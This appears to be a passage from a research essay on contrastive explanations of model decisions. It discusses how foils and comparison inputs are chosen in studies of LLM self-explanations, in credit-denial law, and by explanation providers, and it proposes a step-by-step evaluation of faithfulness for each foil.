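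Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, examined how the choice of follow-up question affects the result. They kept the explanations fixed and varied the follow-up questions, for instance by replacing a key word, changing "all" to "some" or adding background facts. Explanations helped overall, but how much they helped depended strongly on the type of question and on who was predicting. When the follow-up question included extra facts, a stronger observer was right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, compared with 40.5% for a weaker one, so the explanation had less room to improve the stronger observer's predictions. These questions also all had yes-or-no answers.

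### Counterfactuals that the model writes itself

A model can state both halves of the contrast, the foil and the comparison input, when asked what would have to change for its answer to be different. For example, a clinician might ask this about a patient the model has rated at high risk of heart disease, and the model might reply, "If the blood pressure were 110, I would have predicted low risk." Anyone can check this claim by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

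*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could suggest changes to an input that would reverse their own answers. Each of the three tasks had only a few features, so the researchers could run the model on every combination and find the smallest change that would reverse each answer. The models' suggestions nearly always reversed the answer, but they changed far too much. To turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house allowed, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. Such a suggestion is correct but tells the user little about why the model put the original house below the threshold. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. In the task of predicting income, the share of suggestions that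 reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

A suggestion that works therefore shows only that the whole change is enough to produce the foil, and some parts of the change may be unnecessary, as with the edits that MiCE finds. If the suggestion fails, it is a false statement about the contrast it names, and the tester does not need to interpret it.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models from two families could edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the model's own label would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Telling models to identify the key evidence before editing it made the explanations look better, because the edits were smaller and overlapped more with the words human annotators had marked. However, these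 edits changed the label less often.

Kalyvas and colleagues count an edit as faithful if it changes the label at all. When there are more than two labels, an edit can do this without producing the intended foil.

### Supplying what the rejected candidate lacked

Explanations that name a foil allow a more direct test. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had one model write explanations such as "Peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet". A second model used the explanation to decide which snack someone who wanted something sweet had eaten. The researchers then swapped the two options, so that the explanation read "Raisins are salty while peanuts tend to be sweet". If the second model relied on the contrast, the swap should often have changed its answer. Accuracy fell by at most 8%, so the model used the contrast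 only to a limited extent. For questions with five possible answers, the researchers split each question into ten pairs of answers and explained each pair separately.

Rastogi tests the reasons that models give for rejecting a particular option. The models read several short profiles, choose one in answer to a question, and say which candidate they ruled out and what its profile lacked. Rastogi then adds the missing fact to that profile and asks again. In one item, the question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and said it had ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010. The model switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. (The sentence came from another film's profile and was untrue of this one, but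 the model had only complained that the information was missing.)

About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the fact that the model said was missing. Rejecting these complaints does not require a second run.

A switch alone would prove little, because any edit can disturb a language model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, think that existing tests based on changing the input are unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because removing a comma can change the output and the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs. Rastogi's design addresses both points. The models always choose their most probable next token, and asking again without any edit reproduced the original choice in all 1,264 items. There are also four edited versions of each item:

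| | At the rejected candidate the model named | At a candidate the model never mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the missing fact | Tests the stated reason | Tests whether the fact also matters elsewhere |
| Irrelevant sentence of similar length | Controls for adding any sentence | Controls for adding any sentence |

Rastogi records whether the model switches to the edited candidate. This is stricter than counting any change of answer, because the model has to choose the foil it named.

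With three models and four candidates, the missing fact caused a switch to the named rival in 25 items where the irrelevant sentence did not, and the reverse happened in 7 (odds ratio 3.57, 95% confidence interval 1.54 to 8.26). The result stays significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons, and also if any one of the three models is left out. This is evidence that the content of the stated reason can matter, but the effect was uncommon. In most of the roughly 380 items, the two sentences had the same result.

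The full results for these models, with four and with six candidates, are less clear. Each cell gives the odds ratio, followed by the corrected p-value, which counts as significant below 0.05:

| Comparison | Four candidates | Six candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the named rival | 3.57 (0.021) | 2.13 (0.149) |
| Missing fact against irrelevant sentence, at the unmentioned candidate | 2.83 (0.243) | 4.40 (0.017) |
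| Missing fact, named rival against unmentioned candidate | 1.89 (0.243) | 2.04 (0.035) |
| Irrelevant sentence, named rival against unmentioned candidate | 2.11 (0.349) | 4.00 (0.0008) |

Rastogi designed the study mainly to detect the effect of the missing fact at the unmentioned candidate when there were four candidates. That effect was not significant after the correction. It was significant with six candidates, but only because of one model, Mistral. Three other models showed no significant effect in any comparison, though there were too few items to rule out an effect.

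The strongest result comes from adding an irrelevant sentence rather than the stated reason. With six candidates, adding the sentence to the named rival's profile switched the model's choice to the rival in 36 items where adding it to the unmentioned candidate's profile didn't switch the choice to that candidate. The reverse happened in 9 items. The rival is usually the model's second choice, with about twice the other candidate's probability before any edit, so a smaller increase may be enough to make it the first choice. Rastogi could check this explanation only for Llama, and the results were inconclusive. Whatever the cause, anyone who added the missing fact to the rival's profile without testing an irrelevant sentence for comparison would have credited the stated reason with some switches that any sentence would have caused.

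A model's failure to switch does not prove its reason false either, because the rejected candidate may lack several things, and supplying one may narrow the gap without closing it. Rastogi therefore also measured the probability the model gave to the edited candidate. With four candidates, adding the missing fact raised this probability by 3.8 percentage points more than adding the irrelevant sentence did, which agrees with the switches. With six candidates, however, the probabilities and switches for the irrelevant sentence pointed in opposite directions, and none of the three explanations Rastogi tested accounted for this.

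The two kinds of sentence differ in more than the missing fact, because the relevant one also fits the profile more naturally. When Rastogi looked only at the third of items where the two were closest in fluency, the odds ratio for the named rival fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer significant. An added date may also change which answer is correct, which would make switching a sensible response to new evidence. With four candidates, however, the effect was larger on questions where the date could not change the correct answer. The models were small, came from about three independent families, and were all tested on one data set. Even without these problems, the result would show only how the model responds to an edited profile, and Rastogi accepts that it would not establish whether the stated reason caused the original choice.

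The design also requires the unmentioned candidate to lack the named fact, so no item tests a candidate whose profile contained it from the start. Drawing attention to the fact elsewhere should send some choices to such a candidate if the model looks for that fact in every profile, but not if only the place of the edit matters. Rastogi estimates that testing this would take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

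## Who decides which contrast counts

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the foil and the comparison inputs. When a bank or hospital uses a model, that choice can fall to the person who wants an explanation, an institution that makes rules about explanations, or the company that provides them. They may choose different contrasts, and each resulting explanation can be faithful relative to its own contrast.

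### The person who asks

The person asking for an explanation is the obvious one to choose the contrast case, since only they know what puzzled them. But people seldom state it, so the explainer has to guess.

*Why Someone Asked "Why"*, by Besch and Gerstenberg, examines how people make this guess. About 200 people read the same 15 short stories (five scenarios in three versions each). In one scenario, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. A group of about 50 people chose what the questioner meant: why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups of about 50 did not see the why-question. They chose among the three corresponding events in answer to a different question:

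| Question | Correlation with the first group's choice of foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

Answers to "What could have happened instead?" accounted for 67% of the variation in the choice of foil, and adding the other two predictors raised this only to 72%. In one version of the story, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader may suppose that she was hot too or wanted to do Frank a favour. The natural alternative is then that she could have turned on the air conditioning. This counts against the convenient assumption that the foil for a model's output is whichever output the model rated second.

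The stories had no real questioner, so the study shows how readers interpret a question but not whether they interpret it correctly. Besch and Gerstenberg also told participants to assume that the questioner knew as much about the situation as they did, whereas someone who questions a model's decision usually knows less about the model than the provider does. Every answer option contained a foil, so participants could not answer that the questioner had no particular alternative in mind.

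Besch and Gerstenberg gave four language models the same task and sampled 50 answers to each question. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice of foil matched people's in 12 of the 15 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5, the number expected from random guessing. The models' judgements about what could have happened instead also predicted their own choices of foil poorly, accounting for 37% of the variation in GPT-5.2's choices, 31% in Llama's, 16% in Mistral's and 3% in Qwen's. In a stricter analysis of individual choices, no predictor did better for any model than treating the three options as equally likely, whereas answers to "What could have happened instead?" had done much better than that for people. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people may have to state their foil when they ask a chatbot why something happened.

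*Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) found that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. Three annotators read 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations and marked the words in each that explained, for example, why it described the person as a surgeon. In a second version of the task, the question named a foil, such as "rather than a physician". Agreement between the two versions, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the occupation. This was about the same as the agreement between annotators who had answered the same question.

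Naming a foil did make a difference, though. Annotators marked four words on average when the question named a foil and eight when it didn't. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only when there was no foil. If the foil is "physician", a contrastive account predicts this, because physicians have medical degrees too. The kappa values show that the two versions differed no more than individual annotators did, which is compatible with an effect of the foil. The study is better evidence that people can answer a why-question without a particular foil in mind, and that they then include reasons that don't distinguish the fact from a close alternative. An explainer therefore cannot assume that every why-question has a hidden foil.

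Eberle and colleagues also compared attributions with and without a foil in three families of language models. On the biographies, the two kinds of attribution correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5. Leaving out the foil therefore changed the attributions little in RoBERTa but a good deal in T5. The researchers note that a dentist and a psychologist are easy to tell apart, and that a task with hundreds of similar labels might give different results.

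### The law on credit denials

An institution can settle the contrast in advance for everyone. Since 1976, American law has required lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Regulation B sets out how. A discussion thread for bankers, *reg b adverse action*, quotes its wording. The reasons must be specific, and it is not enough to say that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. (The CFPB withdrew separate guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of Regulation B in 2026, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the duty to give reasons remains.)

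The law thus determines the fact (the lender denied the application) and the foil (the lender approved it), but leaves the comparison input partly open. The CFPB says that a lender who uses a scoring system may select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the passing score. The lender may also use the average for all applicants, or any method that gives substantially similar results to either. The notice need not mention the comparison. It can say "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or whose residence it was compared with.

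An invented example shows how much this can matter. A lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 45. An applicant has 30.

| Factor | Applicant | Just approved | All applicants | Very strong applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 10 | 20 | 18 | 25 |
| Level of debt | 15 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 5 | 7 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 47 | 55 | 80 |

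Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on payment record (10 points) and debt (5 points). Matching them on those two factors would raise the applicant's total to 45, enough for approval. People who just passed have only slightly longer credit histories than the applicant, but length of credit history is the largest gap when the comparison is with all applicants (13 points) or with the very strong one (25 points). A notice that named credit history first would accurately describe the gap to a very strong applicant, but a reader would take it to describe the gap to approval.

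Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the lender denied the application rather than approving it, and approval requires only a passing score. They add that one of the two methods in the official interpretation uses people near that score, and that the notice is meant to educate applicants by showing them where they fell short of qualifying. They apply this argument to a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who illustrate it with a reference at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor, although the procedure would also allow a reference on the threshold.

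Another drawback of comparing an applicant with all applicants is that the average includes people the lender rejected. An applicant can be above that average on a feature and still be below the level of those who were accepted. Albini and colleagues give an example in which a feature seems to protect an applicant against rejection when the reference is the whole training set.

Even a well-chosen reference leaves open which factors to replace together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (using a large share of one's credit limit) add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Wells Fargo procedure uses Shapley values, which split the joint effect equally:

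| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the utilization figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

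But when either of two bad factors is enough to cause a penalty, correcting one factor at a time would not reveal their effect, as with the headline words in the Siemens story. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement for Shapley values. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't determine how to rank factors that act together.

A legal contrast applies equally to everyone and doesn't depend on what an applicant thinks to ask, but it answers only one question. Someone who wonders why the lender rejected her but approved her brother needs a comparison with her brother, which the notice does not provide.

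### The company that provides the explanation

The provider decides whatever the law and the asker leave open. This is sometimes reasonable, because the provider knows which outputs the model can give and has data for choosing realistic comparison inputs. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call a situation cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when developers look for errors in their own model or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. A lender facing an applicant who may challenge a rejection is in an adversarial situation, because the lender gains from an explanation that gives the applicant nothing to challenge.

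Bordt and colleagues show how much freedom a provider has. They made a data set with two groups of people, who can be thought of as men and women applying for credit, and calculated Shapley values for one member of the first group. When they changed the reference from that group alone to the whole data set, almost all the attribution moved from one feature to another, even though the person and the model were the same. A reference group of the applicant's own sex hides any reliance on sex, as the male references did in the moving company example.

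Explanations that state a change to the input that would have reversed the decision leave just as much choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such changes for each person in a standard German credit dataset. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) show a rejected applicant for whom switching between methods could bring any feature into the explanation.

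A provider can mislead without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which Bob's model rejects Alice's loan application. Bob tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned up to €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The foil is approval in both cases, and Bob has chosen the comparison input that hides the role of gender. An explanation can therefore pass a test of faithfulness relative to its stated contrast even though the provider chose that contrast to mislead.

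Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, which would have favoured the one about gender. Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that is not the best by the provider's own rule, and they examined whether an auditor could detect it. On income-prediction data, a provider avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status while claiming only to minimize the number of changes. None of the first ten cases showed a discrepancy with the claimed rule, but eight of the first 100 did.

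Ordinary quality measures didn't reliably reveal the selection either. In 25 of 100 comparisons between paired runs, explanations that had to avoid sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than explanations without that restriction, so they looked better by this measure. Even an auditor who can rerun the whole procedure learns only that it could have produced the explanation, and can't tell what the provider tried and withheld. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators and industries agree in advance on how providers must generate and select explanations.

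Even if the contrast were fixed, a provider would still have some freedom to shape the explanation, because it also chooses how the data describe a person. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues, 2025) found that routine decisions, such as how to group ages or encode race, can change which features seem important, and that a provider could use this to hide discrimination.

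Bordt and colleagues go further. They argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, and that anyone able to query the model should ignore the provider's explanations and test it directly. The variety of explanations does not fully support the first claim, because different explanations can accurately answer different questions. But the practical advice is sound, because an examiner who queries the model chooses the comparison inputs herself instead of leaving that choice to the provider.

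### When they want different contrasts

A rejected applicant may want to do better next time or to challenge the decision, a distinction Huang and Grote (2026) draw in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. An applicant who wants to do better needs to know about features they can change, while one who wants to challenge the decision often needs to know about features that should not have counted, such as race or age, which they can't change. One explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

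In Huang and Grote's example, a model rejected Kenji for a job but would have selected him if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. A method that looks for the smallest change might report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to use the fact about race to demand a review, even if race was not the main reason for his rejection. Both facts are about the same decision and the same foil, so he can have both, and there is no need to decide which is the real explanation.

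Space, cost and access to the model are therefore the main limits on using contrasts from every source. The CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, but four reasons can't answer every question. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. This would make it harder for the provider to show only what suits it, and applicants could use knowledge of their own circumstances that the provider lacks.

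They also discuss several limits:

- Repeated queries can reveal private information or enough about the model for someone to copy it.
- The number of possible questions grows exponentially with the number of suspect features. A model might have accepted an applicant who was a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference.
- Applicants may not know what to ask. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen applicants. Huang and Grote suggest that he may not have realized that his condition was relevant to the tests.

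For the last reason, they recommend case workers who help people choose their questions. They also point out that some mistakes can be found without a contrast. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt for an applicant, the easiest way to find the error is to show her the record.

These arguments support dividing the choice of contrast among institutions, applicants and providers. Where interests conflict, an institution such as a regulator should set a minimum set of questions that the provider must always answer, because applicants may not know what to ask and the provider may not want to tell them. Applicants should be able to add their own questions, since answering the regulator's question does not answer theirs. The provider should choose the contrast only where neither of them has, and it should disclose its choice. If a provider refuses an applicant's question because of privacy or cost,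 it should say so instead of answering a different one. Cooperating colleagues have less need for a legal minimum. A doctor, for example, can tell a developer which diagnosis she expected.

### Foils the model could never have produced

People may also ask about an output that the model could never have produced. Suppose a patient asks why the diagnosis model answered "flu" rather than "migraine". The foil meets Khalifa's standard, since the patient may reasonably have expected migraine without knowing that the model has only three diagnoses. But the model has no logit for migraine, so there is no margin to explain and no symptom that made the difference. The accurate reply is that the model's design does not include migraine as a possible diagnosis.

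Pneumonia is on the model's list, but its logit can at most tie with flu's. If ties go to flu, no combination of symptoms makes the model output "pneumonia". We can still say that the cough put flu ahead by 2, because both logits exist. But a doctor who heard only this might infer that the model would output "pneumonia" for a patient without a cough, so she also needs to know that it never does.

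Sometimes the foil is possible, but not through the kind of change the asker has in mind. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on breast cancer data. Both had similarly low error rates. They found many ways to reverse the linear model's output by changing a single measurement, but none for the random forest. If someone asks which single measurement would have changed the random forest's output, the correct answer is "none of them", and a method that must always return a measurement can't return that answer.

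Regulation B covers a similar situation, in which a lender automatically rejects certain applicants, such as minors or people who have declared bankruptcy. Comparing a minor's score with those of people who just passed would produce plausible reasons that had no effect on the decision. The CFPB requires the lender to disclose the factor that caused the automatic rejection. The same approach would work for other impossible foils, with the explainer first saying what rules the foil out. Explainers may be tempted to skip this step, since Besch and Gerstenberg suspect that they tend to favour foils for which they have a coherent answer. An explainer who replaces "migraine" with "cold" without saying so can give a true answer about the fever, and the patient will take it as a reason for ruling out migraine.

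## What a contrast-aware evaluation would look like

Whoever chooses the contrasts, somebody still has to check the explanation against them. An evaluation could do this in seven steps:

1. State the fact, which is the exact output to explain.
2. List the foils and give a reason for including each one.
3. State the comparison inputs, including what stays the same in them.
4. Turn the explanation into a claim about a margin, such as "without the fever, flu would have a smaller lead over cold".
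5. Test the claim separately for each foil.
6. Repeat the test with matched controls.
7. Report the result for every foil before calculating an overall score.

Most of these steps appear in published work. Conti and colleagues, for example, tested heatmaps against a named foil, and Rastogi compared each relevant edit with an irrelevant one. But none of the evaluations discussed so far takes all seven steps. Giving a reason for each foil, grading one explanation against several foils, and presenting the full table before any score are proposals.

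### Stating the question

Without a rule for choosing foils, an evaluator could pick ones that favor the explanation. A foil seems worth including if someone has asked about it or might reasonably expect it, or if the model often confuses it with the fact. The model must also be able to output the foil.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) makes heatmaps for image classifiers, using the model's confusions to choose foils. It counts how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others, then contrasts the predicted class with the three classes most often confused with it. Anyone who has the model and the test pictures can repeat this. But those three classes may not include the foil a person has in mind, since people infer foils from the situation, as Besch and Gerstenberg found. An evaluator should therefore add foils from real questions.

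Some models have no classes to choose from. An image encoder, for instance, turns a picture into a list of numbers without naming what is in it. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user define the contrast with two sets of examples, such as abnormal and normal X-rays. Their method, COCOA, then explains the score

average similarity to the first set − average similarity to the second set

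The example inputs stand in for a fact and a foil that the model has no labels for. Lin and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests with the same two sets of examples they used to build the explanations. By that measure, COCOA beat the alternatives for every model, data set and attribution method they tried. When they scored the same heatmaps by the probability of a class, COCOA did not always win. Testing an explanation with a different contrast from the one it was built for can therefore underrate it.

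An evaluation should report which features must stay fixed in its comparison inputs, as well as which ones change. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) use a small classifier that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both on, or if feature 3 is on, and otherwise outputs 0. Suppose only feature 1 is on, so the output is 0. Switching on feature 3 changes the output to 1 whatever the other features are, but switching on feature 2 does so only if feature 1 stays on. A report that said only "we switched on feature 2" would leave out that condition. Ignatiev and colleagues propose explanations that include such conditions and guarantee that the output changes whenever the conditions hold.

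The fourth step puts the explanation in a form that a test can refute. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) similarly asks researchers who make claims about a model's internals to specify the estimand (the quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions, and the equivalence class (the hypotheses that the evidence cannot tell apart). Here the estimand is the fall in a margin, and the interventions are the permitted changes to the input. The equivalence class is a useful addition because it requires the evaluator to say which other explanations would have passed the same tests.

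### Controls

The evaluator needs to pair every relevant edit with an equally large one that should not matter, like the irrelevant sentences in Rastogi's study. The evaluator also needs to check any automatic scoring. In that study, an early rule for extracting answers from the models' replies returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses where Rastogi could check it. Left uncorrected, this error would have produced six significant results instead of four.

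Another kind of control runs the whole procedure on randomized versions of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this because many interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random settings. Its title refers to a similar failure in neuroscience, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. Twenty randomized runs are enough to make a p-value below 0.05 possible, since the smallest possible value is 1 ÷ (20 + 1).

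Randomizing the model does not suit self-explanations as a control, because a randomized language model writes gibberish. An evaluator could instead pair each answer with an explanation that the model wrote for a different question. If the mismatched explanations pass the test as often as the real ones, the test isn't measuring what the explanations say.

### The diagnosis model, foil by foil

For the patient with all three symptoms, the fact is "flu" and the foils are "cold" and "pneumonia". The comparison inputs remove the symptoms that the explanation names and keep the others. The claim is that removing those symptoms lowers the margin. As a control, changing the patient's name moves neither margin.

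| Reason given | Fall in flu minus cold | Fall in flu minus pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | 0 |
| Cough | 0 | 2 |
| Runny nose | −1 | 0 |
| Fever and cough | 3 | 2 |

Of these four reasons, only "fever and cough" holds against both foils. (All three symptoms together would also pass, with falls of 2 and 2, but the runny nose contributes nothing to flu's lead over either foil.)

To reduce each row to one number, the evaluator can use only the foil the asker has in mind, average over the foils, or take the worst case, which is the smallest fall.

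| Reason given | Asker means cold | Asker means pneumonia | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Cough | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Runny nose | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Fever and cough | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

When we know the asker's foil, measuring faithfulness against it gives the most useful score. An explanation that cites "fever" gets the full score if the doctor wondered about a cold, and zero if the doctor wondered about pneumonia. If the evaluator has to guess the foil, a wrong guess can change the score.

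The average depends on how the model divides up its outputs, so it isn't neutral. Suppose the developers replace "pneumonia" with "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" and give both the formula that "pneumonia" had. The average for fever drops from 1.5 to 1, while the average for cough rises from 1 to 1.33. Cough is now the better reason, although the model uses every symptom as it did before. Weighting the foils by their probabilities would reduce this problem, but it would also bring back the mixture of foils that ordinary metrics use, which nobody chose.

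The worst case doesn't change when a foil splits into identical parts. It suits an explanation that names no foil and claims to account for the output against every alternative. A related rule exists in work on explanations with logical guarantees. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation:

- A "why" explanation is a smallest set of features whose present values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are.
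- A "why not" explanation is a smallest set of features that could change the output if they alone took other values.

They prove that every "why" explanation is a minimal set that shares at least one feature with each "why not" explanation, and vice versa. If ties go to pneumonia, the diagnosis model has two "why not" explanations for this patient, fever alone and cough alone. A set that shares a feature with each must contain both, so fever and cough together are the only "why" explanation.

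The two rules can give different results, because the theorem is about changes in output and the table is about margins. If ties go to flu, pneumonia can never win. Removing the cough then leaves the output at "flu", and fever alone becomes the only "why" and the only "why not" explanation. The cough still provides flu's whole lead over pneumonia, but a test that records only the final diagnosis cannot detect this.

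A worst-case score is also hard to satisfy. With hundreds of foils, a reason that holds against all of them may be as long as the input, and Jacovi and Goldberg noted that people find such complete explanations too much to take in. The score can also be unfair, because "fever" gets a zero even if the asker only wanted to know about a cold. It makes sense to use the asker's foil when someone has named it, and the worst case when the explanation is meant for everyone. The average is best kept for comparing methods over many questions with a fixed list of foils. Readers who have the table can calculate the other scores, whichever one the evaluator chooses.

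### A wrong reason, or the same reason every time

The explanation "The model chose flu rather than pneumonia because of the fever" is clearly unfaithful, since removing the fever does not change the margin between flu and pneumonia. An evaluator can show this with one cell of the table.

Suppose a system answers "because of the fever and the cough" whichever foil the doctor names. Both answers pass, because removing the two symptoms together lowers flu's margin over both a cold and pneumonia. But the model ranks flu above a cold for different reasons than it ranks flu above pneumonia, and a doctor who hears the same answer twice won't learn this. An evaluation can detect this second failure only by comparing answers for different foils.

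Researchers have studied the effect of the contrast case on explanations mainly with heatmaps. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) reports an experiment that replaced the output being explained with a randomly chosen one. Several attribution methods produced almost the same heatmap as before, with a similarity score very close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

Williamson and colleagues made heatmaps for a network's two highest-rated classes, then compared the top 5% of pixels in each heatmap. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below half. On each of two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, four of the five existing methods failed. CASE, which removes what the predicted class shares with its usual rivals, passed on all four networks in the study. On DenseNet-201, all the methods passed when they used the last convolutional layer, but only CASE and one other passed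 with a later layer.

These tests alone cannot show that identical heatmaps for two classes are wrong. If a network tells two breeds of dog apart by their ears, the maps for both breeds should highlight the ears. We also have to know whether the model relies on different parts of the image for each class.

The same study shows why an ordinary faithfulness score cannot replace the overlap test. On VGG-19, masking the pixels chosen by LayerCAM and ScoreCAM lowered the network's confidence by 0.154 and 0.147 on average, compared with 0.132 for CASE. Yet of the three, only CASE passed the overlap test on that network. Williamson and colleagues suggest that masking features shared by several classes can lower confidence a lot, even though those features don't distinguish the classes. Combining the two results into a single score would hide this disagreement.

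### Asking the same question with different foils

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, calls this property target sensitivity and found that researchers had tested it only for heatmaps. Paranjape and colleagues came close to testing it in text when they swapped the fact and the foil inside written explanations. People judged that the swapped explanation favoured the other answer in 67% of cases on one data set and 59% on another. But this tests how a reader or a second model uses an explanation, not whether a model gives different reasons when asked about different foils.

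One could test that as follows:

1. Give a language model a question with at least three possible answers and record its choice, P.
2. Remove each relevant detail from the question in turn, and measure how far P's lead over each rival falls. Keep the question only if different details matter for two of the rivals, Q and R.
3. Return to the original conversation and ask, "Why P rather than Q?" In a separate copy of the conversation, ask, "Why P rather than R?"
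4. Remove the details that each answer names, and measure both margins again.

The result is the difference between two sums:

specificity = effect of each reason on the margin it should explain − effect of each reason on the other margin

If the diagnosis model could write explanations, it might get these results:

| Reason for flu rather than cold | Reason for flu rather than pneumonia | Effect on the right margins | Effect on the other margins | Specificity |
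|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | Cough | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 |
| Fever | Fever | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 |
| Fever and cough | Fever and cough | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 |
| Cough | Fever | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | −5 |

Giving the same reason twice always scores zero. Counting how often the reasons change is not enough, because the reasons in the last row differ but are both wrong. An evaluation also needs to report the separate effects, since the second and third rows have the same specificity but only the third row's reasons hold against both foils.

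The test needs three controls. A model may change its reason because the wording of the question changed, so the evaluator should also ask about the same foil in different words. Removing two details usually disturbs a text more than removing one, so the evaluator should compare each edit with an irrelevant edit of the same size. The third control is to have another model explain the same choice. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models were nearly as useful for predicting a model as its own, so a good score would show that the model's reasons were accurate, but not that it had special access to them.

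The second step discards every question on which the model has the same grounds against both rivals, which could be most of them. The margins are easy to read when the answers are lettered options and the provider reveals their probabilities. Otherwise the evaluator has to run each version of the question many times and estimate the margins from how often the model gives each answer.

### Is every explanation faithful to some contrast?

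A critic might say that this approach makes faithfulness too easy to achieve. With enough foils and comparison inputs to choose from, an evaluator can find a contrast that makes almost any reason the model ever uses count as faithful. For example, "because of the cough" fails when the foil is a cold but passes if the evaluator switches the foil to pneumonia.

The remedy is to fix the contrast before testing. The *Dead Salmons* paper sets out a general version of this idea, in which an explanation is a simplified model that has to answer a stated set of causal questions about the real one. Researchers choose the questions and how much each counts, the kinds of explanation they will admit, and a measure of error. An explanation's score is then

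expected error = average, over the questions, of the distance between the true answer and the explanation's answer

Once researchers have made those three choices, it is an objective matter which explanation has the lowest error. Suppose the three questions are how far flu's lead over cold falls when we remove each symptom. As we saw with infidelity, one attribution has zero error on all three.

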